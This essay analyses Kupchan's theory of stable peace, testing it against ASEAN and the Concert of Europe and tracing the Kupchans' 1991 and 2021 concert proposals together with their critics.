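Britain and the United States also had a strong common interest in opposing the Soviet Union, which would have pushed them to repair relations anyway, and financial pressure did much to force the British withdrawal. Suez therefore cannot show that identity alone saved the friendship, but it does make plausible Bially Mattern's narrower point that an established identity can influence how friends fight and how quickly they make up. Her argument concerns how a friendship already half a century old was maintained, so it does not answer Goddard's objection about how the friendship began.

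Identity can also distort judgment. *Racism, Stereotypes, and War*, an *International Security* article, argues that racism systematically misleads policymakers about the capabilities, interests and resolve of allies and adversaries. A government with this bias might miss a sincere concession from a culturally distant rival, and that mistake would be a more specific obstacle to peace than a general lack of kinship.

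### Identities without ancestry

Kupchan draws on Bruce Cronin to support the claim that communities of states need something in common, but Cronin's argument is broader. *Community Under Anarchy* (Cronin 1999) studies transnational identities, meaning those that cross state borders. Cronin argues that states form a community when they share a characteristic, a relationship and an experience, benefit from depending on each other, and come to see themselves as a distinct group. The shared characteristic can be ethnicity, but it can also be region, type of government or rank, and "great power" is one of his examples. He predicts that governments will form a concert if they identify with one another as great powers and distinguish themselves from lesser ones. If they recognise each other only as sovereign states, he expects a balance of power.

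A shared role could then create the sense of identity that Kupchan attributes to ancestry. The members would feel responsible for order because of their position, whatever their religion or descent. Evidence of such an identity is hard to find outside the cooperation it is meant to explain, and inferring it from that cooperation would be circular. Diplomats' private letters might provide independent evidence if they showed ministers turning down a gain because they thought it unworthy of a great power.

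A common danger is probably a weaker foundation for shared identity than a shared role. Britain and Japan both saw Russia as a danger, but by 1921 this no longer held them together. Cronin thinks relationships based only on common interests stay opportunistic. Still, a danger that lasts for decades can give officials time to form habits and loyalties that outlast it, as happened in the Atlantic alliance.

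The Association of Southeast Asian Nations is the most useful of Kupchan's cases here, because its founders had so little ancestry or religion in common. Indonesia and Malaysia had Muslim majorities, the Philippines was mostly Catholic, Thailand was mostly Buddhist, and most Singaporeans were ethnic Chinese. Kupchan nonetheless finds evidence of cultural commonality in the association's exclusion of Australia and New Zealand, which he attributes mainly to their largely European populations. Ancestry may have helped keep those two countries out, but their exclusion does not show that shared ancestry united the members.

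Seva Gunitsky, in the same roundtable as Goddard, thought opposition to communism and fear of Indonesia explained the founding of ASEAN better. Fear of communism cannot explain ASEAN's later growth, since communist Vietnam joined in 1995. By then the members had long consulted one another and stayed out of each other's internal affairs, and a government could adopt those habits without changing its religion or ideology. The habits have not made war between members unthinkable. Thailand and Cambodia, both overwhelmingly Buddhist, fought across their border for five days in July 2025.

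## The Concert of Europe as a test of the three conditions

Like the founders of ASEAN, the five members of the Concert of Europe had no common religion. Britain and Prussia were mainly Protestant, France and Austria mainly Catholic, and Russia mainly Orthodox. Ministers in Britain and France also had to deal with elected parliaments, while the monarchs of Austria, Prussia and Russia ruled without them. Kupchan still counts the Concert as a success from 1815 to 1848 and as a failure only from 1848 to 1853. It is the only great-power concert among his cases, and therefore the best test of whether great powers need his three conditions to restrain one another.

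### How the powers restrained one another

The powers met often, at congresses in Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, Troppau in 1820, Laibach in 1821 and Verona in 1822, and later through their ambassadors at conferences on particular crises. Jervis explains that because they had promised to discuss major questions together, they regarded a change to the 1815 settlement as legitimate only if the great powers had consented to it.

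They also negotiated as a group with weaker states, especially the Ottoman Empire. This put more pressure on the Ottomans and let each power check that the others were not arranging a private advantage. The powers also wrote promises of self-denial into their treaties. When Britain, France and Russia combined to make the Ottomans grant Greece independence, they agreed not to seek territory, exclusive influence or any trading privilege not open to other nations. Jervis concedes that such clauses may have become a ritual, but a government could not lightly break a promise it had signed.

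Governments often told each other what they planned to do, even when they expected objections. They lost the advantage of surprise, but they could learn how the others would respond and drop a plan that would leave them worse off.

Small states helped keep the great powers apart. According to the encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe*, all of Germany and Italy arguably served as a buffer. The settlement of 1815 also joined Belgium to the Netherlands to make a stronger barrier against France.

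### The quarrel over intervention, 1820–1823

The members disagreed most sharply over revolutions. In January 1820 a military revolt broke out in Spain, and Russia called for a congress to deal with it. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, objected in a cabinet minute of 5 May (*Castlereagh's State Paper of 1820*). He wrote that the powers had united to free Europe from French military rule and to protect the peace settlement, and had never intended "an Union for the Government of the World". Britain would act when a real danger threatened Europe, he argued, but because its system of government was "strongly popular and national in its Character", it could not go to war as a precaution against dangers that might never arise.

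In July a second revolt broke out in Naples, which Austria regarded as its satellite. Austria, Prussia and Russia sent full delegations to a congress at Troppau late that year, while Britain and France sent only observers. On 19 November the three absolutist powers issued the Troppau Protocol, in which they declared that a state which changed its government by revolution, and so threatened others, would cease to belong to the European alliance. They would bring it back by negotiation if possible and otherwise by force. According to Lindley's *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, the British observer returned from a visit to Vienna to find the document already signed. Britain and France refused to sign it.

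Castlereagh replied on 19 January 1821 in a circular to British missions abroad, printed in Hansard as *Circular Despatch to His Majesty's Missions at Foreign Courts*. He called the new principles contrary to Britain's fundamental laws and warned that less well-meaning monarchs could use them to interfere almost anywhere. He rejected a general right to suppress revolutions but accepted that a state might have good reason to suppress a particular one, and he did not oppose Austrian action in Naples, provided that Austria acted for its own security and did not seek to enlarge itself. He also promised that the disagreement would not disturb the alliance's harmony on any other subject.

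Castlereagh kept that promise within the year. In 1821 Greeks rebelled against Ottoman rule, the Turks retaliated with massacres, and Tsar Alexander I, who saw himself as the protector of Orthodox Christians, came close to war with Turkey. Castlereagh joined Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister and a supporter of the Protocol, in persuading the tsar to hold back. They reminded him of his pledges not to act alone, and according to Lindley, Metternich also sent him slanted police reports that made the Greeks look like part of a European revolutionary movement. By mid-1822 Alexander had decided against war.

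The breach over intervention widened. France, which had refused to sign at Troppau, invaded Spain in April 1823 and restored King Ferdinand VII. The three absolutist powers supported the invasion and Britain objected to it. George Canning, Castlereagh's successor, was glad to see the alliance split and wrote, "Every nation for itself and God for us all." Jervis dates the end of the Concert's strongest period to 1822, in the middle of this quarrel.

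The five governments could cooperate on borders and on limiting each other's gains, but not on which regimes should be allowed to exist, because their own political systems gave them opposite interests. A rule against revolutions protected absolute monarchs, while a British ministry that promised to enforce it would have had to defend the promise in Parliament.

The quarrel also illustrates Kupchan's first condition, institutionalized restraint. On 1 February 1821 an MP asked to see Castlereagh's circular, and the next day Castlereagh presented it to the House of Commons. Kupchan expects such openness to reassure other states. Here it showed Austria and Russia that Britain would not help them. Britain's domestic checks made its position clear but also limited what it could promise its partners.

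### Belgium, 1830–1839

In August 1830 the Belgians rebelled against Dutch rule. The Dutch king asked every great power except France for military help, and in October the Belgians declared independence. Their revolution broke up part of the 1815 settlement in one of the most fought-over regions of Europe.

Tsar Nicholas I, Alexander's successor, wanted to suppress the Belgian revolt because it threatened the principle of monarchy. Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, shows why he did not. Russian troops could reach Belgium only through Prussia, and the Prussians would not help because they knew that France would resist and that they would bear the brunt of the fighting. Russia also wanted British support in any war with France, and Britain would not agree to intervention. In November Poland rebelled against Russia and gave Nicholas a more urgent problem.

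On 4 November the five powers opened a conference in London. By late January 1831 they had agreed on Belgium's borders, guaranteed its independence, and promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or "any isolated advantages" for themselves. Ten years after Troppau, three absolute monarchs had accepted the result of a revolution.

In August 1831 the Dutch attacked Belgium. France sent in an army at Belgium's request, persuaded the Dutch to go home, and then kept its troops in Belgium. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, wrote that "the French must go out of Belgium, or we shall have a general war". The British ambassador in Paris put the case bluntly to the French government, with the support of his Austrian, Prussian and Russian colleagues, and France withdrew in early September.

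The Dutch still held Antwerp and rejected the settlement the conference proposed that October. A year later Britain and France decided to force them out. Russia left the conference, Austria and Prussia protested, and many feared a European war. French troops marched back into Belgium on 15 November 1832 while British ships blockaded the river Scheldt. The Dutch gave up Antwerp and the French withdrew. The Netherlands and Belgium did not sign a final treaty until 19 April 1839.

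The powers kept a regional revolt from becoming a general war, but they relied on threats as well as consultation. Some of the most important talks took place in Paris, outside the conference. In 1832 two members used force over the protests of the other three, which can hardly be called a joint decision. The powers did better at keeping their promise not to seek private gains, since France sent its army into Belgium twice and annexed nothing.

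In 1832 the powers split by regime type, with the two constitutional monarchies against the three absolutist ones. But they lined up differently in other crises. In January 1815 Britain and France allied with Austria against Russia and Prussia. In 1840 Britain joined all three absolutist powers against France, which was supporting the ruler of Egypt in his conquest of Syria.

Public opinion did not consistently favour peace either. In 1840 much of France demanded war, and King Louis-Philippe avoided it by forcing out his prime minister, Adolphe Thiers. In Prussia, which had no national parliament, ministers thought the public would support a war only if France attacked first. Kupchan calls institutionalized restraint helpful but not necessary. The Concert confirms that it is not necessary but offers little evidence that it helped.

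### The aristocracy argument and Gunitsky's objection

Kupchan attributes the Concert's success to his second condition, compatible social orders. The five states had different regimes, but in his account aristocratic elites dominated all of them, and the elites' similar social position offset the political differences. The Concert ended when industrialization advanced at different speeds and made the five social orders less compatible, and when the revolutions of 1848 weakened the old elites' hold on power.

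Jervis describes how a shared fear of revolution could produce restraint. Leaders after 1815 believed that war and revolution caused each other. A king who humiliated a neighbouring king might bring him down, and the unrest could then spread. Governments therefore largely stopped stirring up rebellion in each other's countries. As late as 1854 the king of Prussia said he would defend Austria against revolution "from pure love of Prussia, from self-preservation". Even the French monarchy had a reason to keep the peace. To overturn the settlement it would have had to mobilize the whole nation, as the revolutionaries of the 1790s had done, and it might not have survived the attempt.

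In the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues, Seva Gunitsky doubts that Kupchan's conditions were present. He cites Kupchan's own statement that the members had "diverse social orders", "considerable diversity as to regime type" and no "high degree of cultural commonality" (p. 197), and his concession that strategic rivalry continued and war had not become unthinkable (p. 189). Gunitsky concludes that two supposedly necessary conditions were missing from a case that Kupchan calls a success, as was the condition that is merely helpful. He adds that Britain and Russia held back in 1815 because neither could risk provoking the rest of Europe, and that such restraint is not a concession.

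Kupchan's brief reply to Gunitsky does not discuss the Concert, but the aristocracy argument gives him a good answer on social order. Russian landlords owned serfs, while English landlords rented their estates to farmers who paid wages, so the five social orders were diverse. But their elites were alike, and those elites conducted foreign policy. On this reading, page 197 describes whole societies, while the theory requires only that their dominant groups not threaten each other. Gunitsky's last point is also weak. Kupchan can accept that Britain and Russia acted from necessity, because he expects the first concessions to come from strategic need.

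But the aristocracy argument fits the dates poorly. Aristocrats ran the governments on both sides of the quarrel of 1820. If aristocratic rule kept the peace, France should have become more dangerous after the revolution of 1830, when its leading ministers included Thiers, a former journalist, and François Guizot, a history professor, neither of them an aristocrat. Yet France continued to hold back. When Britain entered the Crimean War against Russia in 1854, an earl led its cabinet and most of his colleagues came from aristocratic families.

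Historians also disagree about whether 1848 ended the Concert. The encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe* argues that the system survived the revolutions because the powers did not exploit each other's troubles. Russia, which could have profited from the Austrian Empire's collapse, sent an army to save it. The article blames the Crimean War as much on individual governments' poor crisis management as on a general breakdown of the Concert. Müller (2019), in *The Concert of Europe*, argues that the Concert worked for a full century, including two long periods without a great-power war. Kupchan's explanation fits best if the Concert broke down soon after 1848. Industrialization came too late to explain the decline if the Concert was already weak by 1822, and a Concert that lasted to 1914 would have outlived the social order that was supposed to sustain it.

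Solidarity among the elites also had limits. In *Metternich's League to Preserve Peace and the Conservative Elites' Doubts*, Šedivý (2023) finds that before 1848 conservative rulers and statesmen, not just their liberal critics, were losing confidence that the post-Napoleonic order could protect small countries and preserve peace.

Gunitsky has the stronger case on cultural commonality. Kupchan counts religion as part of it, and religion strained the Concert when Russia nearly went to war over Greece out of sympathy for fellow Orthodox Christians. A defender of Kupchan could point to a narrower culture among the people who ran foreign policy. Guizot wrote that professional diplomats formed "a society of their own" within Europe, with its own principles and customs. But this kinship came from a profession and a rank, which is not what Kupchan means by cultural commonality.

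Kupchan could also answer that the Concert was only partly a stable peace, so it cannot refute a claim about what stable peace requires. But he would then have to stop counting the Concert as a success for his theory. The better conclusion is that the five powers practised restraint without reaching stable peace. They did so with little common culture, and with social orders that were similar only among the ruling elites.

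### Four other explanations

Jervis attributes the Concert mainly to the war that preceded it. A long war against a state seeking dominance makes the victors reluctant to fight again, and they must stay united in case the defeated state recovers. After 1815 France was intact and still strong, so the other four great powers still had a reason to cooperate. After 1945 the occupying powers divided Germany, which removed much of that reason. Jervis expects such a concert to weaken as memories of the war fade, a new generation takes office and each government comes to believe it has sacrificed more than the others.

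Jervis's theory is fairly encouraging for powers with unlike regimes, because it requires them to fear the same disaster but doesn't require them to share a form of government. The liberal powers worried less about revolution than the absolutist ones did, but they too feared its most radical forms. In this case, though, the disaster had already happened, so nobody had to be persuaded that it was possible. Jervis also thinks this kind of cooperation needs more than two major powers. If one of five powers cheats another, the victim can hope for help from the other three, so it risks less by cooperating than it would if there were only two powers and nobody else to help.

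In *Explaining the emergence of great power concerts*, Miller (1994) argues that concerts depend on the character of the states, not the number of powers. He thinks shared norms come mainly from similar regimes and ideologies. He contrasts the nineteenth century with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to form a concert. His theory is the most discouraging about cooperation between unlike regimes. Miller adds that whatever prevents a concert may also obstruct more limited joint diplomacy, as it did in Washington and Moscow's repeated attempts to work together in the Middle East.

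The disputes of 1820 show that the Concert's members differed considerably in regime and ideology. Miller could reply that a constitutional monarchy and an absolute one were much closer than American capitalism and Soviet communism. That is reasonable, but his comparison cannot show how much difference a concert can survive, because it covers only one concert and one failure, and these also differ in the number of great powers and the existence of nuclear weapons.

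Lindley credits the meetings themselves. Five governments that can talk only in pairs need ten meetings before each has spoken to all the others, and by the tenth the news from the first may be out of date. If all five meet together, they can exchange the same information in an afternoon. He compares the Concert's first five crises with the partition of Poland in 1772, which the powers handled without such a forum, and finds that meetings modestly improved what governments knew about each other.

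Lindley finds little evidence that meetings between the powers relieved unwarranted fears, and much more evidence that they made threats quicker and clearer. His best example comes from the Congress of Vienna, where Prussia claimed all of Saxony and Russia backed it. On 3 January 1815 Britain, Austria and France signed a secret defensive alliance. The next day Alexander asked Castlereagh whether the rumours about it were true, and Castlereagh's answer left him in little doubt that they were. Russia then pressed for a compromise, and Prussia settled for about two-fifths of Saxony.

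Rendall weakens this example by pointing out that Alexander had made it known before the alliance that he was looking for a compromise. The episode also took place ten months before the powers agreed to hold regular meetings. Still, Lindley's argument implies that a forum does not depend on similar regimes, because even rivals with nothing in common can benefit from learning quickly what the other side will fight for. But a forum does not give them a reason to want peace.

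Rendall looks for that reason in the balance of power and in the caution of particular rulers. He examines moments when a great power could have gone to war or seized territory and asks what stopped it.

| Crisis | Who held back | What they passed up | Rendall's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland and Saxony, 1814–15 | Russia | A war for dominance in Europe that it probably thought it could win | Alexander preferred a settlement once he had what he wanted in Poland |
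| Russo-Turkish War, 1829 | Russia | Constantinople | Officials expected no immediate resistance but feared a hostile coalition later, and thought Russia large enough |
| Belgium, 1830 | Russia and Prussia | Armed help for the Dutch king | Both feared war with France, and the Prussian king hated war |
| Syria, 1840 | France | War on behalf of the ruler of Egypt | France faced four powers alone, and Louis-Philippe feared war and unrest at home |

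The case of 1829 is the most striking, because the Russian army was approaching Constantinople and the tsar's advisers did not expect anyone to stop it. Rendall relies partly on internal letters and memoranda, in which officials had less reason to pose as peaceful. They wrote that Russia needed secure borders more than new land. But Russia did not show the same restraint where no great power stood in its way, and in the same years it was conquering the Caucasus.

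Rendall doubts that norms held the powers back, but does not dismiss them entirely. He thinks Alexander's commitment to the Concert and hostility to revolution mattered at least as much to his decision in 1821 as fear of a coalition. Lindley, another sceptic, calls that decision one of the clearest cases of Concert norms changing what a state did. A paper from RAND, an American research institute, goes further and argues that leaders spoke and states behaved very differently from how realists would expect.

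Rendall argues that different kinds of regimes can restrain each other without agreeing on values. He finds that the five powers agreed less and less on values, yet the peace held because four of them were basically content with the existing order and France was too weak to overturn it alone. On this account, restraint requires less than Kupchan's theory suggests, but it is also less secure, because a more ambitious ruler can end it. Rendall thinks the peace broke down in the 1850s largely because of particular governments' choices and domestic politics, since the balance of power had hardly changed.

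Rendall closes by comparing tsarist Russia with present-day China. Many people in the West took Russia's size and its repression at home as signs that it meant to expand in Europe, and their suspicion helped cause the Crimean War. Rendall fears that the West could make the same mistake about China. He was able to check Russia's intentions in papers that British ministers of the time could not read.

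## The Kupchans' concert proposals of 1991 and 2021

Charles Kupchan first called for a new concert nineteen years before he published his theory of stable peace. He and his brother Clifford published *Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe* in the journal *International Security* in the summer of 1991, as the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe was dissolving. NATO had lost the enemy it was built to oppose, and nobody knew what the Soviet Union would become. The brothers wanted the former enemies to manage European security together, guided by a few great powers.

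The idea suited a revived interest in collective security. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Trouble with Collective Security* (1995) traces this revival partly to the end of the superpower rivalry, partly to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and partly to the Clinton administration's preference for working through the United Nations.

### Balancing by agreement

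In an ordinary balance of power, each government decides for itself whether to oppose an aggressor. A government far from the danger may leave the burden to others, or step in too late. The Kupchans thought regulated balancing would work better. Under it, states would agree beforehand to combine against any aggressor, so that it faced a much stronger coalition rather than an equal one.

Suppose a government would gain 10 points by conquering its neighbour and lose 10 by failing. It has an 80 per cent chance of beating the neighbour alone, but only a 20 per cent chance if the other powers come to the neighbour's defence. If it sees a 30 per cent chance of that, its overall chance of winning is 62 per cent, and an attack looks worthwhile. If an agreement raises the chance of outside help to 60 per cent, the government's chance of winning falls to 44 per cent, and it does better not to attack.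 With these numbers, the agreement can deter an attack without making the others' help certain, as long as the government thinks that help is more likely than not.

The brothers also expected an institution to make aggression rarer. Governments that meet regularly and disclose their military plans have less reason to suspect that each other's weapons are meant for attack, which eases the security dilemma.

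The Kupchans placed possible institutions on a scale from ideal collective security to a concert. Under ideal collective security, every member accepts "a legally binding and codified commitment" to resist aggression wherever it occurs. They called a concert an "attenuated form of collective security", using the term more broadly than its strict sense. They thought the ideal version required too much of governments, and that a concert could secure much of the benefit with a weaker commitment.

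### The three preconditions of 1991

The brothers did not think such an institution could work at all times. They set three preconditions:

- No state may be so strong that all the others together could not defeat it.
- The major powers must have basically compatible views of what a stable and acceptable international order looks like, and none may be intent on overturning it.
- The major powers must have a minimum of political solidarity. Their leaders have to believe that an international community exists and that preserving it serves their own countries in the long run.

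The third precondition requires more than the second, because two governments could both be content with Europe's borders and still do nothing when another country's border was attacked.

The first is hard to apply to nuclear powers. In 1991 the rest of Europe and the United States could have outmatched the Soviet army, but no coalition could have defeated the Soviet Union without risking its own destruction. A concert of nuclear powers can therefore threaten a small aggressor much more credibly than it can threaten one of its own members.

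The Kupchans judged that Europe met all three preconditions, largely because Mikhail Gorbachev had given up the old Soviet aims. These 1991 preconditions have almost nothing in common with the conditions in Kupchan's 2010 book. They concern how strong the great powers are and what their leaders want from the international order, while the 2010 conditions concern what the countries are like inside: whether anyone checks the ruler, which groups hold power, and whether the two peoples feel related. A one-party state and a democracy could meet the 1991 preconditions despite having incompatible social orders and no sense of kinship.

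The two lists are most alike on solidarity, but in 1991 it could rest on an interest in international order shared by a few hundred ministers and diplomats, whereas by 2010 Kupchan was looking for affinity between whole peoples. This is partly because the 1991 article is about what great powers need to deter aggression jointly, while the 2010 book is about what enemies need before war between them becomes unthinkable.

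### A small group inside a large conference

The brothers wanted to build their concert inside the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), a forum that had brought together the two Cold War blocs and the neutral states since the 1970s. The CSCE was already acquiring permanent bodies. *CSCE mark II* (Anstis, 1992) describes how the Paris Charter of 1990 created a council of foreign ministers and a committee of senior officials to prepare the council's meetings and act for it. But thirty-four governments had signed the charter, and the CSCE made decisions by consensus.

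The Kupchans proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Germany form a security group to steer the full conference. The five would consult continually on the main questions of European security, while the other members would keep the conference as their forum. NATO would stay in place as insurance until the new arrangement proved effective.

If Hungary and Romania had quarrelled over the Hungarian minority in Transylvania, either could have blocked action by the full conference under the consensus rule. The five members of the security group, which would have included neither country, could have agreed on terms, offered observers, warned both governments against using force, and then brought the matter to the rest of the conference. This would have been quicker, but Hungarians and Romanians would have had good reason to resent it.

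### Betts, Joffe and Mearsheimer

The critics disputed nearly every step of the argument, beginning with the claim that institutions help cause peace. Josef Joffe, a German political commentator, argued in 1992 that collective security works only when it isn't needed, because it depends on every major power accepting the existing order, and in that case there is no aggressor to resist. Richard Betts, an American scholar of military strategy, similarly argued that year that enthusiasts had mistaken an effect of peace for its cause.

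John Mearsheimer, the harshest of the critics, thought Joffe's objection unfair. In *False Promise of International Institutions* he replied that a collective security system exists to deal with the few states that reject its rules, so it needs most states to accept the order but not all. This defence only partly helps the Kupchans, because their second precondition is that no major power rejects the order. Their concert could deal with a small aggressor, but it would end if a great power turned against the order.

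Mearsheimer's own objection was that a state that trusts its neighbours' pledges and neglects its own defences will be in deep trouble if the pledges fail. He listed nine demanding requirements that the pledges would have to meet under full collective security. A concert avoids some of these requirements, but only because its members promise less.

| What collective security requires | Mearsheimer's reason for doubt | In a concert |
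|---|---|---|
| States can tell the aggressor from the victim | People still argue over who caused the First World War | Still difficult, though the powers can broker a settlement without naming a culprit |
| All aggression is wrong | Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia drove out Pol Pot | The powers can judge each case |
| States will act against their friends | The United States would hardly fight Britain or Israel | Still difficult |
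| Old enemies can keep order together | Other Europeans would resist order kept by Germany and Russia | Harder, because the great powers are in charge |
| Members share the burden | Britain, France and Russia each tried to make its allies bear the cost of fighting Germany | Still difficult |
| Help comes quickly | The coalition to free Kuwait took more than six months to assemble | Fewer governments to consult, but no fixed plan |
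| States will join distant wars | The West preferred to contain the fighting in Yugoslavia | The powers may choose containment |
| States give up the freedom to stay out | Democracies will want to debate each war | Members keep that freedom |
| States that abhor war will fight one | Supporters of collective security prefer diplomacy and sanctions | Still difficult |

Mearsheimer also considered concerts incompatible with collective security, rather than a milder form of it. Under collective security, states are supposed to stop calculating the balance of power. In a concert, great powers coordinate because the balance leaves them nothing to gain from fighting each other, and they often carve out spheres of influence. He thought serious attempts to connect the two had begun after the Cold War, above all with the Kupchans, and could find no earlier theorist who had treated concerts as a limited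 form of collective security.

He seems right about the theory, which matters in practice because a concert that only reflects the balance of power will last as long as the balance does and will not change what its members want. But members of the original Concert sometimes held back when nobody would have stopped them. Russia did so outside Constantinople in 1829, though its officials feared facing a hostile coalition later. The balance of power explains most of the restraint, but perhaps not all.

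Betts's most serious warning was that a system designed for peace could help cause a war, because states might let their defences run down while expecting help that never came. Rendall (2002), in *Concerts and Collective Security*, describes this fear of complacency, and of balancing too late, as a main theme of the critics. In the earlier example, if the neighbour trusts the agreement and cuts its army, the aggressor's chance of beating it alone might rise from 80 to 95 per cent. Even if the others are 60 per cent likely to help, the aggressor now wins half the time and an attack breaks even, so the disarmament has cancelled the agreement's whole deterrent effect.

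The brothers answered Mearsheimer in *The Promise of Collective Security*, published in the same journal in the summer of 1995. They complained that he had defined collective security so narrowly that he refuted only the ideal version, which they had not proposed for Europe. They had claimed that regulated balancing works better than self-help when the preconditions hold, but not that it could restrain a determined aggressor among the great powers. They also didn't think a failed concert would leave its members worse off, because the states with the most at stake would resist an aggressor with or without the institution.

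Wendt (1995), who studies how dealings between states shape their identities, also objected to Mearsheimer's classification in the same issue. He saw collective security as an approach to international order that people can defend on several theoretical grounds, not as a theory of how institutions work.

The Kupchans had the stronger argument about definitions. Their reply to the charge of complacency holds only if members keep the forces they would have needed without a concert, and the 1991 plan kept NATO for that reason. But members that keep those forces give up the savings that make a concert attractive, and governments after the Cold War were impatient to cut defence spending.

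### What Europe built instead

European governments never set up the security group. Akobia writes in a doctoral thesis that they ended up with a network of overlapping institutions instead of the single structure that scholars such as the Kupchans had hoped for. The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995. It observed elections and sent missions to troubled regions, but it had no great-power leadership or means of enforcement.

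The nearest thing to the Kupchans' proposed group was the Contact Group, which the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany formed outside the CSCE in 1994 to coordinate their diplomacy over the war in Bosnia. Its members were the five powers on the brothers' list, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union. That summer the group proposed giving 51 per cent of Bosnia to a federation of Bosniaks and Croats and 49 per cent to the Serbs. The Bosnian Serbs refused, and the war went on for more than a year, until Croatian and Bosnian offensives and a NATO bombing campaign changed the military situation. The Dayton agreement of 1995 then used the same division.

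Bosnia is modest evidence for both sides. The five powers agreed on a formula and, unlike their predecessors in 1914, did not let a Balkan war set them against each other. But they could not agree to impose the formula when doing so might have saved lives, and Mearsheimer counted the failure to stop the Yugoslav wars as a bad sign for any collective system in Europe.

He noted Russia's deep opposition to NATO's expansion and wrongly concluded that the alliance was unlikely to move east in any meaningful way. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004. Kupchan himself had warned in 1994 that enlargement would divide Europe again. In 1997 the alliance gave Russia a consultative council but no veto. Two years later NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo despite Russian objections and without the UN Security Council's approval, and Russia suspended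 its participation in the consultative council.

Moscow would have preferred to rely on the OSCE. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* explains that this was the only collective security organization in Europe where Russia had a full voice. The preference may show that Russia would have joined a concert in good faith, or that it wanted to weaken NATO, which it could not control. Russia's conduct toward its neighbors was already mixed. In 1992, well before NATO decided to expand, Russian troops intervened in Moldova on the side of separatists.

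Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. A great power that conquers its neighbours does not accept the existing order, so Europe no longer meets the Kupchans' second precondition. It is harder to tell whether Europe met it in 1991. If Russian leaders were always going to reject the loss of their empire, the concert would have broken up over Ukraine or a similar dispute, but if they turned against the order because others had shut them out of running it, the security group might have prevented that change. The Kupchans' theory cannot settle the question, because they treat the great powers' aims as a precondition for a concert and say little about how membership might change them.

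Nobody tried the plan as designed, so the history does not refute it. The CSCE had broad membership but no great-power leadership, and the Contact Group had that leadership but only for one conflict at a time. But almost any failed peace could be defended in the same way, by saying that a precondition was missing, and the Kupchans gave no test for judging a great power's intentions in advance. Their plan also needed the United States, at the height of its power, to share control of European security with a collapsing rival. No government was willing to do that, which is some evidence against the plan.

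The idea still has advocates despite the war in Ukraine. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Case for Collective Security in Europe After the War in Ukraine* argues for replacing the balance of power with collective security once the fighting ends. By its count, more than one and a half million soldiers have died or been wounded, so the trust that Mearsheimer thought essential is even scarcer than in 1991.

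### The global concert of 2021

In 2021, Kupchan and Richard Haass extended the idea of a concert from Europe to the world. The six seats in their concert would go to the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and the European Union, which together accounted for roughly 70 per cent of both global economic output and global military spending. Aspenia Online quotes them as basing membership on "power and influence rather than values or regime type". The African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN and the Organization of American States would not be members, but would keep delegations at the concert's headquarters to give other regions a channel to the six.

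Members of the concert would consult on immediate crises without binding votes. They would also reserve time for slower problems, including new rules for matters that existing institutions cover poorly. Like the settlement of 1815, the concert would respect sovereignty. Members would oppose the use of force to change borders or overthrow governments unless an international consensus supported it.

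The proposed concert would be more tightly organized than the old Concert, whose members had no permanent staff. The American Spectator's *Now Is Not the Time to Give In to Globalism*, a hostile review, describes permanent representatives who would meet regularly with the support of a small secretariat. This is meant to avoid a problem with the G7 and the G20, two clubs of large economies. According to a shorter statement of the proposal for the Council on Foreign Relations, their leaders fly in, haggle over a communiqué and leave. The UN Security Council sits permanently, but the statement argues that the veto encourages its permanent members to make speeches and block one another. America's alliances admit mostly democracies, so they are badly suited to dealing with China or Russia.

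Haass and Kupchan don't propose that the global concert defeat an aggressor among its six members, so it has no counterpart to the first precondition of 1991. They have kept the consultation from the earlier plan but dropped the military half, so Mearsheimer's worries about automatic commitments hardly apply. It is unclear whether talk alone would change what the members do, but the Concert of Europe suggests that it can help governments learn quickly what their rivals will fight for.

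Stewart Patrick, who then worked for Haass running the Council's programme on global governance, called their case "provocative, seductive but ultimately unpersuasive". He set out his criticism in World Politics Review's *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone*. He notes there, as Haass and Kupchan themselves admit, that an order China, Russia and the democracies can all accept will have shallower norms. It might include a rule against invading neighbours, but probably not one about how governments treat their own citizens.

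Patrick's *Four Contending US Approaches to Multilateralism* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) groups American ideas about international cooperation into four models. The charter model relies on the United Nations, to which every state belongs. The club model unites established democracies, the concert model seeks joint action by the major powers, and the coalition model assembles whichever states suit the problem. A club can agree on more demanding rules than a concert, but it cannot bind the rivals it leaves out. If the aim is to prevent an accidental war between two hostile powers, a limited rule that both accept is more useful than a demanding one that only one of them has signed.

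The proposal is more open to criticism for the states it leaves out. In 1815 five powers could settle most European questions because no other state in Europe could resist them. Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Turkey would have no seat in the global concert, yet each can frustrate its neighbours' plans. The regional delegations would make this exclusion less insulting, but an organization such as ASEAN can seldom speak for all its members on a contested question.

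### From one concert to several

Kupchan now argues for a system of concerts. In the interview with Georgetown SFS, he describes them as informal steering groups of key players that would give direction from above. Most order would come from below, as authority passed to the regions, each with its own rules. He compares the present to the end of the nineteenth century, when British dominance was fading and industry was replacing agriculture, and notes that two world wars followed. He wants governments to build the next order before another great-power war, whereas Jervis's three concerts all formed after one.

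Having several concerts could answer the complaint about membership, because each could include the states relevant to its problem. A group on pandemics could include Brazil, and one on shipping could include Indonesia. But the great powers would then have to keep promises in several concerts at once, and Kupchan sees a problem on the American side. He says the bipartisan centre that once kept American foreign policy steady has collapsed, so policy swings widely whenever power changes hands. A concert is more exposed to these swings than a formal alliance because no treaty binds a new president to his predecessor's commitments.

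Passing authority to the regions carries a different danger. The strongest state in each region may write the rules there, and the result could look much like a sphere of influence. Stacie Goddard, who reviewed Kupchan's 2010 book, has described what that might mean in an essay for Foreign Affairs' *The Committee to Run the World?* (2025).

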